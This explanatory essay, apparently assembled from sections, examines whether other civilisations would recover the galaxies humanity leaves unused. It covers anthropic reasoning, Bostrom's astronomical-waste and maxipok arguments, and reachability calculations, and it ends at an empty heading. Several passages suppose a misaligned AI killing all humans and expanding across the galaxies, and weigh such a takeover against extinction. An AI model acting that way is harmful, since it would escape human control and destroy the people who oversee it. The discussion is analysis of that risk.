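# Whether early civilisations capture resources that later ones would otherwise reach

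## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An *expanding civilisation* is a civilisation, or the AI systems it leaves behind, that spreads beyond its home star system and keeps the resources it takes. Some writers call this a "space-faring" or "grabby" civilisation. Humanity may one day give rise to one, and its descendants could then use the matter and energy of a great many galaxies. Otherwise, those galaxies might stay empty for ever, or another civilisation might arrive later and use them.

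The answer affects how much would be lost if humanity died out. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that starlight is wasted when nobody uses it, which makes human extinction an enormous loss. The loss is smaller if other civilisations would have used the same stars. Maxime Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, quotes an exchange on this point between the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill wrote in 2023 that if aliens will settle the Milky Way anyway, preventing human extinction changes how its resources are used, not whether they are used. Ord replied that he thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the region it could affect, though he called the alternative "still quite a plausible possibility".

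### Shares and amounts

The *recovered share*, q, is the fraction of the resources a civilisation takes that others would eventually have reached without it. The rest, 1 − q, is the *unique share*, which would otherwise have stayed unused for ever. "Others" includes civilisations that do not exist yet, even ones that would have arisen inside the territory taken if it had been left alone.

Suppose that 1,000 galaxies lie within Earth's reach. Other civilisations get to 950 of them first, and Earth's civilisation takes the other 50. If Earth's civilisation had never existed, others would have taken 30 of those 50, and 20 would have stayed empty. The recovered share is then 60 per cent and the unique share is 40 per cent.

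The number of galaxies that a civilisation alone makes available is its total holding multiplied by its unique share. Here that is 50 × 0.4, or 20 galaxies. A civilisation that started much earlier might hold 10,000 galaxies with a unique share of only 5 per cent, and it would add 500. So a civilisation with a high recovered share can still make a large contribution.

*Saturation* is the share of all reachable resources that would be taken even if a given civilisation never existed. In the example it is 98 per cent, since 980 of the 1,000 galaxies would be used without Earth's help. Riché calls the idea that others would take most resources anyway the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. He gives two versions of it, one about resources in general and one about the resources that humanity's descendants would take. The first can be true when the second is false. If others would have recovered only 5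 of Earth's 50 galaxies, saturation would still be above 95 per cent, but the recovered share would be 10 per cent.

### Why some galaxies are out of reach for ever

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds neighbouring galaxies together, but every galaxy beyond the Local Group is getting farther away, so a probe's target recedes while the probe travels. Cosmologists account for this with *comoving distance*, which they measure on a grid that stretches with the universe, so that galaxies keep nearly fixed coordinates. Even if a probe keeps the same speed relative to the galaxies around it, it slows down on this grid, because the squares are growing and it crosses fewer of them each year.

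A simplified universe shows why this sets a limit. In it, all distances double in each fixed period. If the probe crosses 100 squares in the first period, it crosses 50 in the next, then 25, and so on. The total approaches 200 but never reaches it, so the probe can't reach a galaxy 201 squares away, however long it travels.

The *reachable universe* is every place that a probe leaving Earth now could ever reach. It shrinks the longer we wait. In the simplified universe, a probe that leaves one period late travels only 100 squares in total. Other civilisations have reachable regions centred on their own homes, which overlap only partly with Earth's, so a galaxy that Earth can reach may be one that no other civilisation can ever reach. Without these limits, a neighbouring civilisation could recover almost anything given enough time.

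### Extinction, alignment and the two aims

In this debate, *extinction* means any outcome in which no expanding civilisation comes from Earth. Unlike the ordinary sense of the word, this includes a future in which humanity survives for a long time but never leaves Earth, and excludes one in which an AI system kills every human being and then spreads to other galaxies.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, adopted a similar convention for a week of debate in March 2025. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) defines "our" extinction as the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth. A future in which conscious AI systems have killed all humans but live good lives does not count as extinction. One commenter asked whether a takeover by a misaligned AI would count, and the organiser replied that the definition needed some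 refining.

The convention follows what happens to the galaxies, though it sounds perverse. Extinction leaves them available to others, while an AI that expands takes them, whatever it then does with them. The commenter who had asked about takeovers therefore considered a takeover by a misaligned AI worse than the complete destruction of life on Earth if aliens stood a good chance of colonising the same region and shared the commenter's preferences better than the AI did. If there were no aliens, the commenter considered the takeover better.

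*Alignment* here means success in making the civilisation or AI that expands from Earth pursue good ends. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. In Riché's broader sense, whatever expands must hold something close to ideal moral values and have the power to act on them, which requires some success in governing AI as well as in building it.

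The debate compares two aims. One is to raise the chance that any civilisation expands from Earth, for example by preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that nobody survives. The other is to raise the chance that a civilisation that expands is aligned. An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. If the chance of expansion is 50 per cent and half of the civilisations that expand are aligned, there is a 25 per cent chance of an aligned expansion, a 25 per cent chance of a misaligned one and a 50 per cent chance of none.

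- Raising the chance of expansion to 60 per cent gives 30 per cent aligned, 30 per cent misaligned and 40 per cent none.
- Raising the aligned proportion to 60 per cent gives 30 per cent aligned, 20 per cent misaligned and 50 per cent none.

Both efforts raise the chance of a good outcome from Earth by the same amount. They are equally good if no other civilisation would ever reach the galaxies and a misaligned AI would produce nothing of value. But if others would reach them and do something worthwhile, the second effort is better, because it leaves the galaxies open to them more often.

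A real project can serve both aims. Another commenter on the announcement pointed out that preventing an AI takeover might be the best work for both, much as avoiding a serious car crash protects a person from dying or surviving with a worse life.

### Reasoning from humanity's own existence

How much others would recover depends on how common expanding civilisations are, and nobody has ever observed one. The *Fermi observation* is that we see no sign of other civilisations and that none has reached us. This limits how common expanding civilisations can be, since if they were very common, one should have reached us by now. It is harder to tell whether humanity's own existence suggests that civilisations arise easily, because any civilisation that asks the question will find that it exists, however rare civilisations are.

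A small example shows where the rival approaches disagree. There are two possible worlds, equally likely before anyone considers their own existence. One contains a single copy of us and the other a thousand. The copies are identical down to the position of every particle, so none can tell which copy it is, and all of them make the same choices. The thousand-copy world stands in for a universe where civilisations arise easily and others would probably recover a good deal of the resources. Someone offers every copy a ticket that pays £1 if the thousand-copy world is real. How much should a copy pay for the ticket?

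The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) weights each hypothesis by the number of observers like us it implies. The thousand-copy world has a thousand times as many, so its probability rises from one half to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen reference class. If the class contains only copies of us, everyone in it is a copy in either world, and the odds stay even. But the answer depends heavily on the choice of class. If the class also includes a million other observers in each world, a random member is about 999 times as likely to be a copy of us in the thousand-copy world as in the other, so the answer is very close to SIA's.

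SIA and SSA are rules for forming beliefs, whereas *causal decision theory* (CDT) is a rule for choosing an act by considering only what it causes. One copy's purchase does not cause any other copy to buy, so each copy considers only its own ticket. A copy that follows CDT will pay up to 50p if it got its probabilities from SSA with the narrow class, and up to 99.9p if it got them from SIA.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) also takes into account what an act is evidence for. A copy that buys a ticket learns that every other copy is buying one too, so in the thousand-copy world it counts a thousand tickets. If it cares about all the copies' winnings, it will pay up to 99.9p for a ticket even though it believes the two worlds are equally likely.

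*Anthropic decision theory* (ADT) leaves the probabilities unchanged but counts the effects of all copies who decide as we do. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) as a way to settle what to do without first settling what to believe. Suppose each copy can pay £x for a ticket that returns £1 if there are 1,000 copies and nothing if there is only one, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected total winnings are ½ × 1,000(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive for any x below 1,000/1,001. For someone who cares about the average winnings per copy, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and the limit falls to 50p.

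The table gives the highest price for a copy that cares about total winnings, with the narrow reference class for SSA.

| Beliefs | Choice | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | CDT | 50p |
| SIA | CDT | 99.9p |
| SSA | EDT | 99.9p |
| SIA | EDT | 99.9999p |
| Left at even odds | ADT | 99.9p |

The last digits in the SIA and EDT row come from counting the copies twice, once in the probabilities and once in the stakes. The three identical prices illustrate Armstrong's point that someone who uses SSA with EDT generally acts like someone who uses SIA with CDT, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which theory a person holds.

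SIA has a well-known problem. Bostrom, who set out both assumptions in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), imagines physicists with two surviving theories of the cosmos, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them to cancel the deciding experiment because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely to be true. Bostrom finds this absurd and rejects SIA. Armstrong's approach makes the problem much less serious, because the philosopher can bet without claiming to know the experiment's result. A philosopher who cares about everyone's total winnings will still bet at extreme odds, but only because so many copies would share in the win. One who cares only about their own winnings will bet at even odds.

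A person can therefore reject SIA and still have reason to act as if civilisations were common. Riché writes in a forum comment that work against extinction has a much smaller scale under EDT than under CDT, because under EDT other civilisations would recover most of what Earth left behind.

The ticket pays each copy the same £1 in either world, but the number of galaxies each copy adds can depend on how many competitors it has. Suppose that a lone humanity would take 1,000 galaxies that nobody else could ever reach, while each of the thousand copies in the crowded world would add only one. Preventing extinction then adds 1,000 galaxies in either world, so the two worlds deserve equal weight in that decision. Any serious estimate therefore has to include both the number of copies, which gives the crowded world more weight, and the competition, which reduces how much each copy's survival adds.

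### The values behind the debate

Most people in this debate care impartially about the total good, wherever and whenever it occurs. Riché addresses his argument to "impartial longtermists" who also care about what their exact copies bring about. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the very distant future is a moral priority. Caring about the total matters here as much as being impartial, since the ADT buyer who cared about averages would pay no more than 50p.

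Many people do not share these values. A column in Common Dreams (2021) discusses the writer Phil Torres's complaint that this view can make every present problem short of extinction seem almost trivial, while justifying nearly anything that helps humanity survive long enough to leave Earth. The column notes that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of where history was heading to justify their crimes, though it does not accuse today's longtermists of wanting atrocities. Estimating the share of resources that other civilisations would recover cannot answer this complaint, which is about what should matter. Even if others recovered everything, there would still be a case against nuclear war or a lethal pandemic because, as Riché notes, the reasons that concern people alive now would remain.

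## 2003: the astronomical waste argument and its critics

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with a rough count of the lives that nearby stars could support. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might surround each star with computers that together perform 10⁴² operations per second. Bostrom estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he assumed that a simulated person could have experiences just like ours.

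Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star and dividing by the operations one brain requires gives 10³⁸ people alive at once. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom also gave a figure for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If an average star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. He cared only that the numbers are huge, whichever estimate is used.

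He assumed that these lives would be worth living. His argument also requires that good things add up across people and do not count for much less because they happen later. A non-utilitarian who values friendship or noble character could reach the same conclusion, provided they think more of these things is better.

### From speed to safety

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of expanding sooner, even though reaching the stars one second earlier would add more lives than any charity could save. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our choices could realistically shift the start of expansion by only years or decades, whereas a catastrophe that prevents expansion loses the whole period. He therefore wrote that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

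Bostrom did not show the working, but his cautious biological estimate reproduces the result:

- With 10²³ people alive at once and lives of a century, each year contains 10²¹ lives.
- A billion years contains 10³⁰ lives.
- One percentage point of that is 10²⁸ lives.
- Dividing 10²⁸ by 10²¹ gives 10⁷, so the percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay.

The number of lives cancels out, so the estimate with simulated people gives the same answer. The answer depends on how long the galaxies stay usable, and 5 billion years would raise it to 50 million years. The calculation also assumes that eventual success is almost certain. If the chance were only one half, the expected loss from delay would be about half as large, and the percentage point would be worth about 20 million years of delay.

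Ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of never expanding by just one millionth of a percentage point. This calculation leaves out some distant galaxies that a late start puts permanently out of reach.

### If somebody else would use the stars

All of this assumes that nobody uses the galaxies humanity never reaches. Bostrom came close to discussing this point in a footnote, where he wrote that the Virgo Supercluster holds only a small part of the resources humanity might colonise, but that in a larger region we can be less certain that no alien civilisation would get there before us. The footnote doesn't cover aliens who would arrive later if humanity died out, though their arrival would reduce the loss.

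The same gap appears in *Astronomical Waste* (Peter, 2007), a Bayesian Investor Blog post about Bostrom's paper. Peter warned that people who had not thought carefully about the Fermi paradox might overestimate the chance that most of the universe is *already* occupied. The philosopher Derek Parfit came nearer to the full premise in remarks that MacAskill quotes in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* Parfit thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings, and said that in that case only we could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.

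"Astronomical waste" has come to mean two different losses. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* separates what is lost by expanding late, which Bostrom's subtitle describes, from what is lost by never expanding, which later writers usually mean.

Other civilisations would reduce the loss from humanity never expanding, but they would reduce the loss from a short delay only if they arrived during it. A civilisation that arrives a hundred million years later can't collect starlight that has already escaped. It would use whatever is left, however, so if humanity never expands, the stars go to waste only from the time we would have reached them until another civilisation does.

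Suppose a region will be usable for a billion years, and other civilisations would arrive 300 million years later than humanity would have and use it equally well. They would recover 70 per cent of the energy. A reduction of one percentage point in extinction risk would then be worth 3 million years of delay instead of 10 million. In general, it is worth 10 million × (1 − q) years, where q is the share of the energy that others would recover, not just the share of galaxies they would reach.

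Safety is still far more important than speed. A ten-year delay would lose more value than that percentage-point reduction in risk gains only if other civilisations would recover more than 99.9999 per cent of the energy. The premise that others would recover it matters much more in the choice between preventing extinction and improving alignment.

### People who already exist

Bostrom's main argument counts lives that never begin as a loss. On a *person-affecting* view they are not a loss, because an outcome is bad only if it is bad for some particular person. Bostrom considered a version of this view in which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. In practice, this version gives most weight to people alive today, because almost any large decision changes who is born later.

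His advice then depends on whether anyone alive in 2003 could benefit from settling space. If nobody could, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. Bostrom considered this a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. A person with this view could reasonably work on any of these problems, depending on where they could do the most good.

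However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough such as radical life extension below about 1 per cent. Even at that chance, some people alive today might gain billions of subjective years, provided that humanity survives and the technology arrives before they die of old age. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to trade safety against speed, and gives speed much more weight than a total utilitarian, who should always choose safety when the two conflict.

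Aliens make almost no difference to this version of the argument, because people who die in a catastrophe lose the same amount whether or not another civilisation later uses the stars.

### The rule to avoid existential disaster

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into a rule called *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The definition includes cases where a civilisation survives but stagnates for ever, or reaches advanced technology in a hopelessly flawed form.

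Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern. He distinguished it from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because some risk of existential catastrophe always remains, a follower of maximin would act as if catastrophe were coming, which Bostrom joked would mean starting to party.

Maxipok puts extinction and a disastrous AI takeover in the same category, although an expanding AI would take galaxies that extinction would leave open to other civilisations.

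The rule also ignores how good an OK outcome is. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine that terrorists have weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice. But if the future without it is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without.

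MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect into the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe and the value it adds by changing what happens if there is no catastrophe. Here the government's action gains one point from survival and loses five from the worse future. If others would recover 60 per cent of what an extinct humanity left behind and use it equally well, the gain from survival falls to 0.4 points.

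In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that futures may fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that many civilisations that start out good enough might gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. Bostrom had already conceded that existential risk is a less useful concept if futures vary continuously in value. Maxipok therefore depends on a theory of how civilisations develop, which we can't infer from the number of stars.

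### Tiny chances of vast value

When the stakes are this large, even a tiny probability can determine which action is best. Bostrom estimated in 2012 that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives, assuming a population of one billion for a billion years. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

He estimated that a future among the stars with simulated minds could contain 10⁵² lives. He wrote that if this figure had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs multiply out to 10³⁰. With either number, a change too small to detect outweighs saving a billion people for certain, and many readers will suspect that something has gone wrong.

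One response is to put an upper limit on value. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of 100 billion wonderfully happy people. They say it would go against common sense to trade this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better still. If value has a low enough limit, no outcome is good enough to justify such a gamble. A limit on the value of the whole universe would also make aliens matter even if they never came near our galaxies. If they had already brought the total close to the limit, humanity could add very little.

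Bostrom can reply that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on tiny probabilities. He cited 10 to 20 per cent as a typical estimate of existential risk this century, though he stressed that such estimates are subjective. A risk that large would deserve serious attention even from someone who cared only about life on Earth. But a single donor or researcher may change that risk only minutely, so the reply works better for a government than for an individual.

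The largest estimates also assume that a civilisation that gets through this century will go on surviving. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent every century, humanity would complete about four more centuries on average. Spreading to many star systems might lower the risk, but that is a further assumption.

### Singer and the hinge of history

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer raised Torres's complaint about longtermism in *The Hinge of History* (Singer, 2021), a column that Project Syndicate published on 8 October 2021 and Common Dreams carried two days later. He was responding to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had suggested that we may be living just before the galaxy fills with life. The column's title comes from Parfit, who had called this period the hinge of history.

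Singer wondered whether it was self-important to think that humanity is essential to this process, since "if we don't populate the Milky Way galaxy, someone else will". He weighed this against Fermi's question of why nobody has made contact. He also mentioned a 2018 paper by Oxford researchers, from which Karnofsky had concluded that intelligent life is probably extremely rare. Singer accepted that Karnofsky's picture could be true.

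He was more worried about how people might act on it. He recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now and in the near future. Even if this is the hinge of history, he wrote, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve matters as almost anything else.

That is hard to believe when a project targets a particular danger. A vaccine against an engineered virus seems more likely to prevent extinction than a school does. The Prindle Institute (2022) defended Singer more narrowly, arguing that only so many people can usefully do targeted work and many of us lack the talents for it, so we may do most for the future by spreading good values and building fairer societies.

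MacAskill argued in 2020 that we do not live at the hinge of history. Singer's advice is compatible with this, because education would still have been worth providing. His advice is also more attractive if other civilisations would recover the galaxies.

### Tabarrok's neighbours

Singer mentioned the possibility of other settlers only briefly, but Maxwell Tabarrok built an argument on it in 2022. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* includes Tabarrok's argument among the few earlier discussions of the subject. Tabarrok imagines an astronomer who finds lights on the dark side of a planet orbiting Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Two civilisations so close together would suggest that the galaxy contains billions.

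Tabarrok argues that if humanity has alien neighbours, anyone who values aliens' lives and does not discount the future should worry much less about human extinction, because another civilisation would fill the gap and much of what humanity gained by expanding would come at others' expense. Parfit had thought that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent of people, because the survivors could rebuild. Tabarrok thinks neighbours would remove most of this difference.

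He therefore rejects maxipok in favour of maximising expected value, which makes bold strategies more attractive. Suppose that a cautious course has a 95 per cent chance of survival and leads to a future worth 100, while a bold one has an 80 per cent chance and leads to a future worth 110. If humanity is alone, the cautious course has the higher expected value, at 95 compared with 88. If others would produce a future worth 90 after human extinction, the bold course has the higher expected value, at 106 compared with 99.5.

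This reversal holds only if failure means extinction, so Tabarrok's argument fits biotechnology better than AI. He includes AI among the technologies that look better if there are aliens, but an AI that escaped human control might take the galaxies itself. If the bold course failed in that way and the AI produced nothing of value, the bold course would still score 88 and the cautious course would score higher.

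The comparison of wars is also weak because an advanced civilisation could support far more life in the solar system alone than Earth does today. Unless other civilisations would arrive almost immediately, killing the last 1 per cent of people would still destroy much more than killing the first 99 per cent.

Tabarrok himself wrote that, given the lack of evidence for other civilisations, it is fair to assume they are very rare, and that priorities should change if we learn otherwise. His argument also assumes that aliens would create value comparable to ours, which is a separate dispute.

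### What Bostrom has changed

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024), a draft paper, is mainly about other civilisations. Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, AI systems, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He recommends humility towards them, and suggests that insisting on human norms at all costs may be wrong and unwise.

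Even if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations, the galaxies we leave behind might go uncollected, because almost all of those civilisations would be too far away to reach them. Bostrom considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains any civilisation besides ours. If the host cannot reach our region, it may want humanity to build a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, that respects the host's norms here.

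Bostrom tentatively concludes that a delay in collecting resources would matter little to the host, but that a delay that made superintelligence less likely ever to exist would matter more. He similarly ranked failure as worse than delay in 2003, but his description of human values has changed. The 2003 calculation treats value as proportional to resources, so one galaxy for certain is as good as a 1 per cent chance of 100 galaxies. In 2024 he wrote that we would much rather have the one galaxy for certain. People with that preference would lose little by sharing the universe if they kept a modest part of it.

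The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about whether aliens want to expand and whether advanced minds come to think alike.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if a superintelligence cures ageing. If x is the probability that the superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

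That figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under his basic formula is about nine years, by which time the risk is still about 19 per cent. A total utilitarian would keep waiting, since another year would remove nearly two percentage points of risk, which by the 2003 calculation is worth roughly 20 million years of delay. More broadly, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment.

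Bostrom has not withdrawn his 2003 argument. The 2026 paper cites it as showing that very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. The 2003 paper had already linked that stance to speed, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, repeats the link.

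Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Commenters on LessWrong objected that existing people care about humanity's future, so a count of their own remaining years misses part of what they want. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. But how governments spend is weak evidence of what they ought to value. Another commenter defended person-affecting views on moral grounds, arguing that creating new happy people is not obviously the altruistic thing to do while existing people suffer.

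Bostrom lists aliens among the "arcane" considerations that he regards as important but leaves out of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal point of view as well, but he warns in the preface that this work might never get done. Neither paper contains an estimate of how much other civilisations would recover.

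## 2013–2016: how a starting date limits what a civilisation can reach

If humanity died out, another civilisation could recover only the galaxies it could still reach. The later it set off, the fewer there would be. Two short formulas describe this limit.

Divide a probe's journey into many short periods, each of length dt. If the probe keeps a steady speed v relative to the galaxies around it, it covers a distance of v dt in each period. Meanwhile the comoving grid is stretching. The *scale factor*, a(t), is the size of a grid square at time t compared with its size today, so today it equals 1. On the grid, the probe therefore advances by only v dt/a(t) in each period. Adding up all the periods from the launch at time t₀ onward gives R, the greatest comoving distance the probe can ever reach:

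R = ∫ v/a(t) dt, from t = t₀ to t = ∞

Probes that leave in all directions fill a sphere with this radius, and its volume is

V = (4π/3) R³

Five billion years ago the scale factor a(t) was about two-thirds, so a year of travel at the speed of light crossed about 1.5 light years on the grid. Today it crosses 1 light year, and in 10 billion years it will cross about half a light year. A civilisation that starts later reaches less far, even at the same speed, because it misses the years when travel covered the most distance on the grid.

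*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives 16.5 billion light years as the limit for a signal that leaves Earth now at the speed of light. Ord calls everything within that distance the *affectable universe*. Light from a galaxy at its edge arrives stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength, a redshift of 1.8. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same redshift and notes that most galaxies in very deep photographs, such as the Hubble Deep Field, now lie beyond this boundary. We can still see light they emitted long ago, but no probe that leaves today can reach them.

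The limit exists only because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Ord points out that if the acceleration stopped, a probe could eventually reach any galaxy. However rare civilisations were, each would in time meet others on every side, leaving little that only one of them could reach, although most matter might have decayed by then. The idea of a unique share therefore depends on the standard theory of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration.

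### Probes that could cross between galaxies

The formulas don't establish whether anyone could build such a probe. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach using technology that known physics allows. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, because if travel between galaxies is feasible, we have to explain the absence of visitors from millions of galaxies, not just from our own.

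Each probe's payload is a *replicator*, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that it would weigh 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. They repeated the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator based on a detailed design from 1980.

A fixed launcher, such as a long electromagnetic gun, accelerates the probe, so the probe needs a rocket only for braking. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun powers the launcher. Machines would build the swarm by taking Mercury apart, and each new collector would supply energy for making more. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that this would take 31 years.

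They considered three main designs. In the table, c is the speed of light.

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Probes sent per galaxy | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 0.8c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

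The fusion design needs the most energy, about six hours of the swarm's output, which explains the paper's title. With 500-tonne replicators it would need 11,400 years' worth, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

These distances are shorter than the formula gives because the probes coast after launch, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. A probe that held a steady 0.5c would reach 7.7 billion light years and cover about seven times the volume of one that coasted after launch at that speed. At 0.99c, holding a steady speed increases the volume by only about half. Ord suggests that a craft could stay close to its top speed by splitting the journey into shorter trips and accelerating again at the start of each.

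Armstrong and Sandberg thought their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency were the most vulnerable part of the design. They calculated that about 31 unshielded probes, rounded up to 40, would have to leave at 0.99c for one to reach the most distant galaxies. The required number rises exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as many dangerous particles, roughly 700 trillion probes would be needed. Shielding might solve the problem, but they left it out of their calculations.

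Advanced civilisations may also not want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that every group within every civilisation would have to share that preference, since a small group would have the resources to launch the probes alone. A civilisation might even send "police probes" everywhere to stop others from expanding. A galaxy that humanity left behind could then be occupied by these probes and still go unused.

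A civilisation that spread this far would lose contact with much of its own territory. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) shows that if the civilisation expands at a steady 0.26c, half of its final volume can never send a signal back to the home galaxy. The share that can is 1/(1 + v)³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, so at 0.8c it is only 17 per cent. Nobody at home could find out what became of the probes in the rest of the volume, or correct them, whatever aims they had at launch.

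### The cost of waiting

Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and loses about three of them every year. That loss is huge in absolute terms, but it is only about one part in 5 billion a year, or about 0.000002 per cent over a century.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
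| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

These percentages are nearly the same for any steady speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light. In the formula for R, the speed v multiplies the whole sum, so it cancels out when we compare one starting date with another.

Speed does matter for the absolute amount, because the volume grows with the cube of the distance. A civilisation travelling at 0.1c reaches a thousandth of the volume it would reach at the speed of light. Ord therefore sees little reason to hurry. A year's wait is worthwhile if it improves the chance of survival or the quality of the resulting civilisation by one part in 5 billion, or the speed of the probes by a third of that.

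In 2003 Bostrom estimated that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about 10 million years of delay, based on the energy that goes to waste while nobody uses it. Ord gives a reason to think waiting wastes much less. Stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If a civilisation could use such a process, it would lose almost nothing by arriving after some of the starlight had gone. The main loss from a delay would be the galaxies that moved out of reach, and it takes about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the reachable ones. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth about 50 million years of delay.

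The same possibility makes a late arrival by another civilisation more valuable, since most of the energy would still be there. A separate dispute arose in 2025 over how quickly unused resources decay.

### Head starts of billions of years

Civilisations may start billions of years apart, because suitable planets have formed over billions of years. Differences on that scale affect what a civilisation can reach much more than any delay humanity is likely to choose.

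Suppose that every civilisation travels at a steady 0.8c. With the cosmological measurements that Armstrong and Sandberg used, the formulas give:

| Start | Distance reached (billion light years) | Volume compared with a start today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion years ago | 17.3 | 2.7 times |
| Today | 12.4 | 1 |
| 10 billion years from now | 6.6 | 0.15 times |

The last column is the cube of the ratio of the distances. For the early start, 17.3/12.4 is about 1.4, and 1.4³ is about 2.7. Ord's slightly different measurements give about 2.6 and 0.17.

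A start 5 billion years earlier therefore increases the volume by 170 per cent, while a century's delay reduces it by about 0.000002 per cent, an effect nearly 100 million times smaller. A civilisation can shorten its own delays but cannot change when its planet formed, so even one that launches as soon as it can will reach a much smaller volume than one that evolved billions of years earlier.

These figures also imply an upper limit on how much a latecomer could recover. If a new civilisation arose in the Milky Way 10 billion years after humanity died out, it could reach at most 15 per cent of the volume that humanity could have taken. If it arose after only 100 million years, it could still reach about 98 per cent.

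Distance also limits recovery. Suppose two civilisations start at the same time and each can reach a distance R. If their homes are xR apart, each can reach a share of the other's sphere equal to 1 − ¾x + x³/16, for any x up to 2. That share is 63 per cent when the homes are half of R apart, 31 per cent at R and zero at 2R. Ord says that, with travel at the speed of light, a civilisation starting now more than 33 billion light years away could never affect anything that we could affect.

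### When civilisations appear at random

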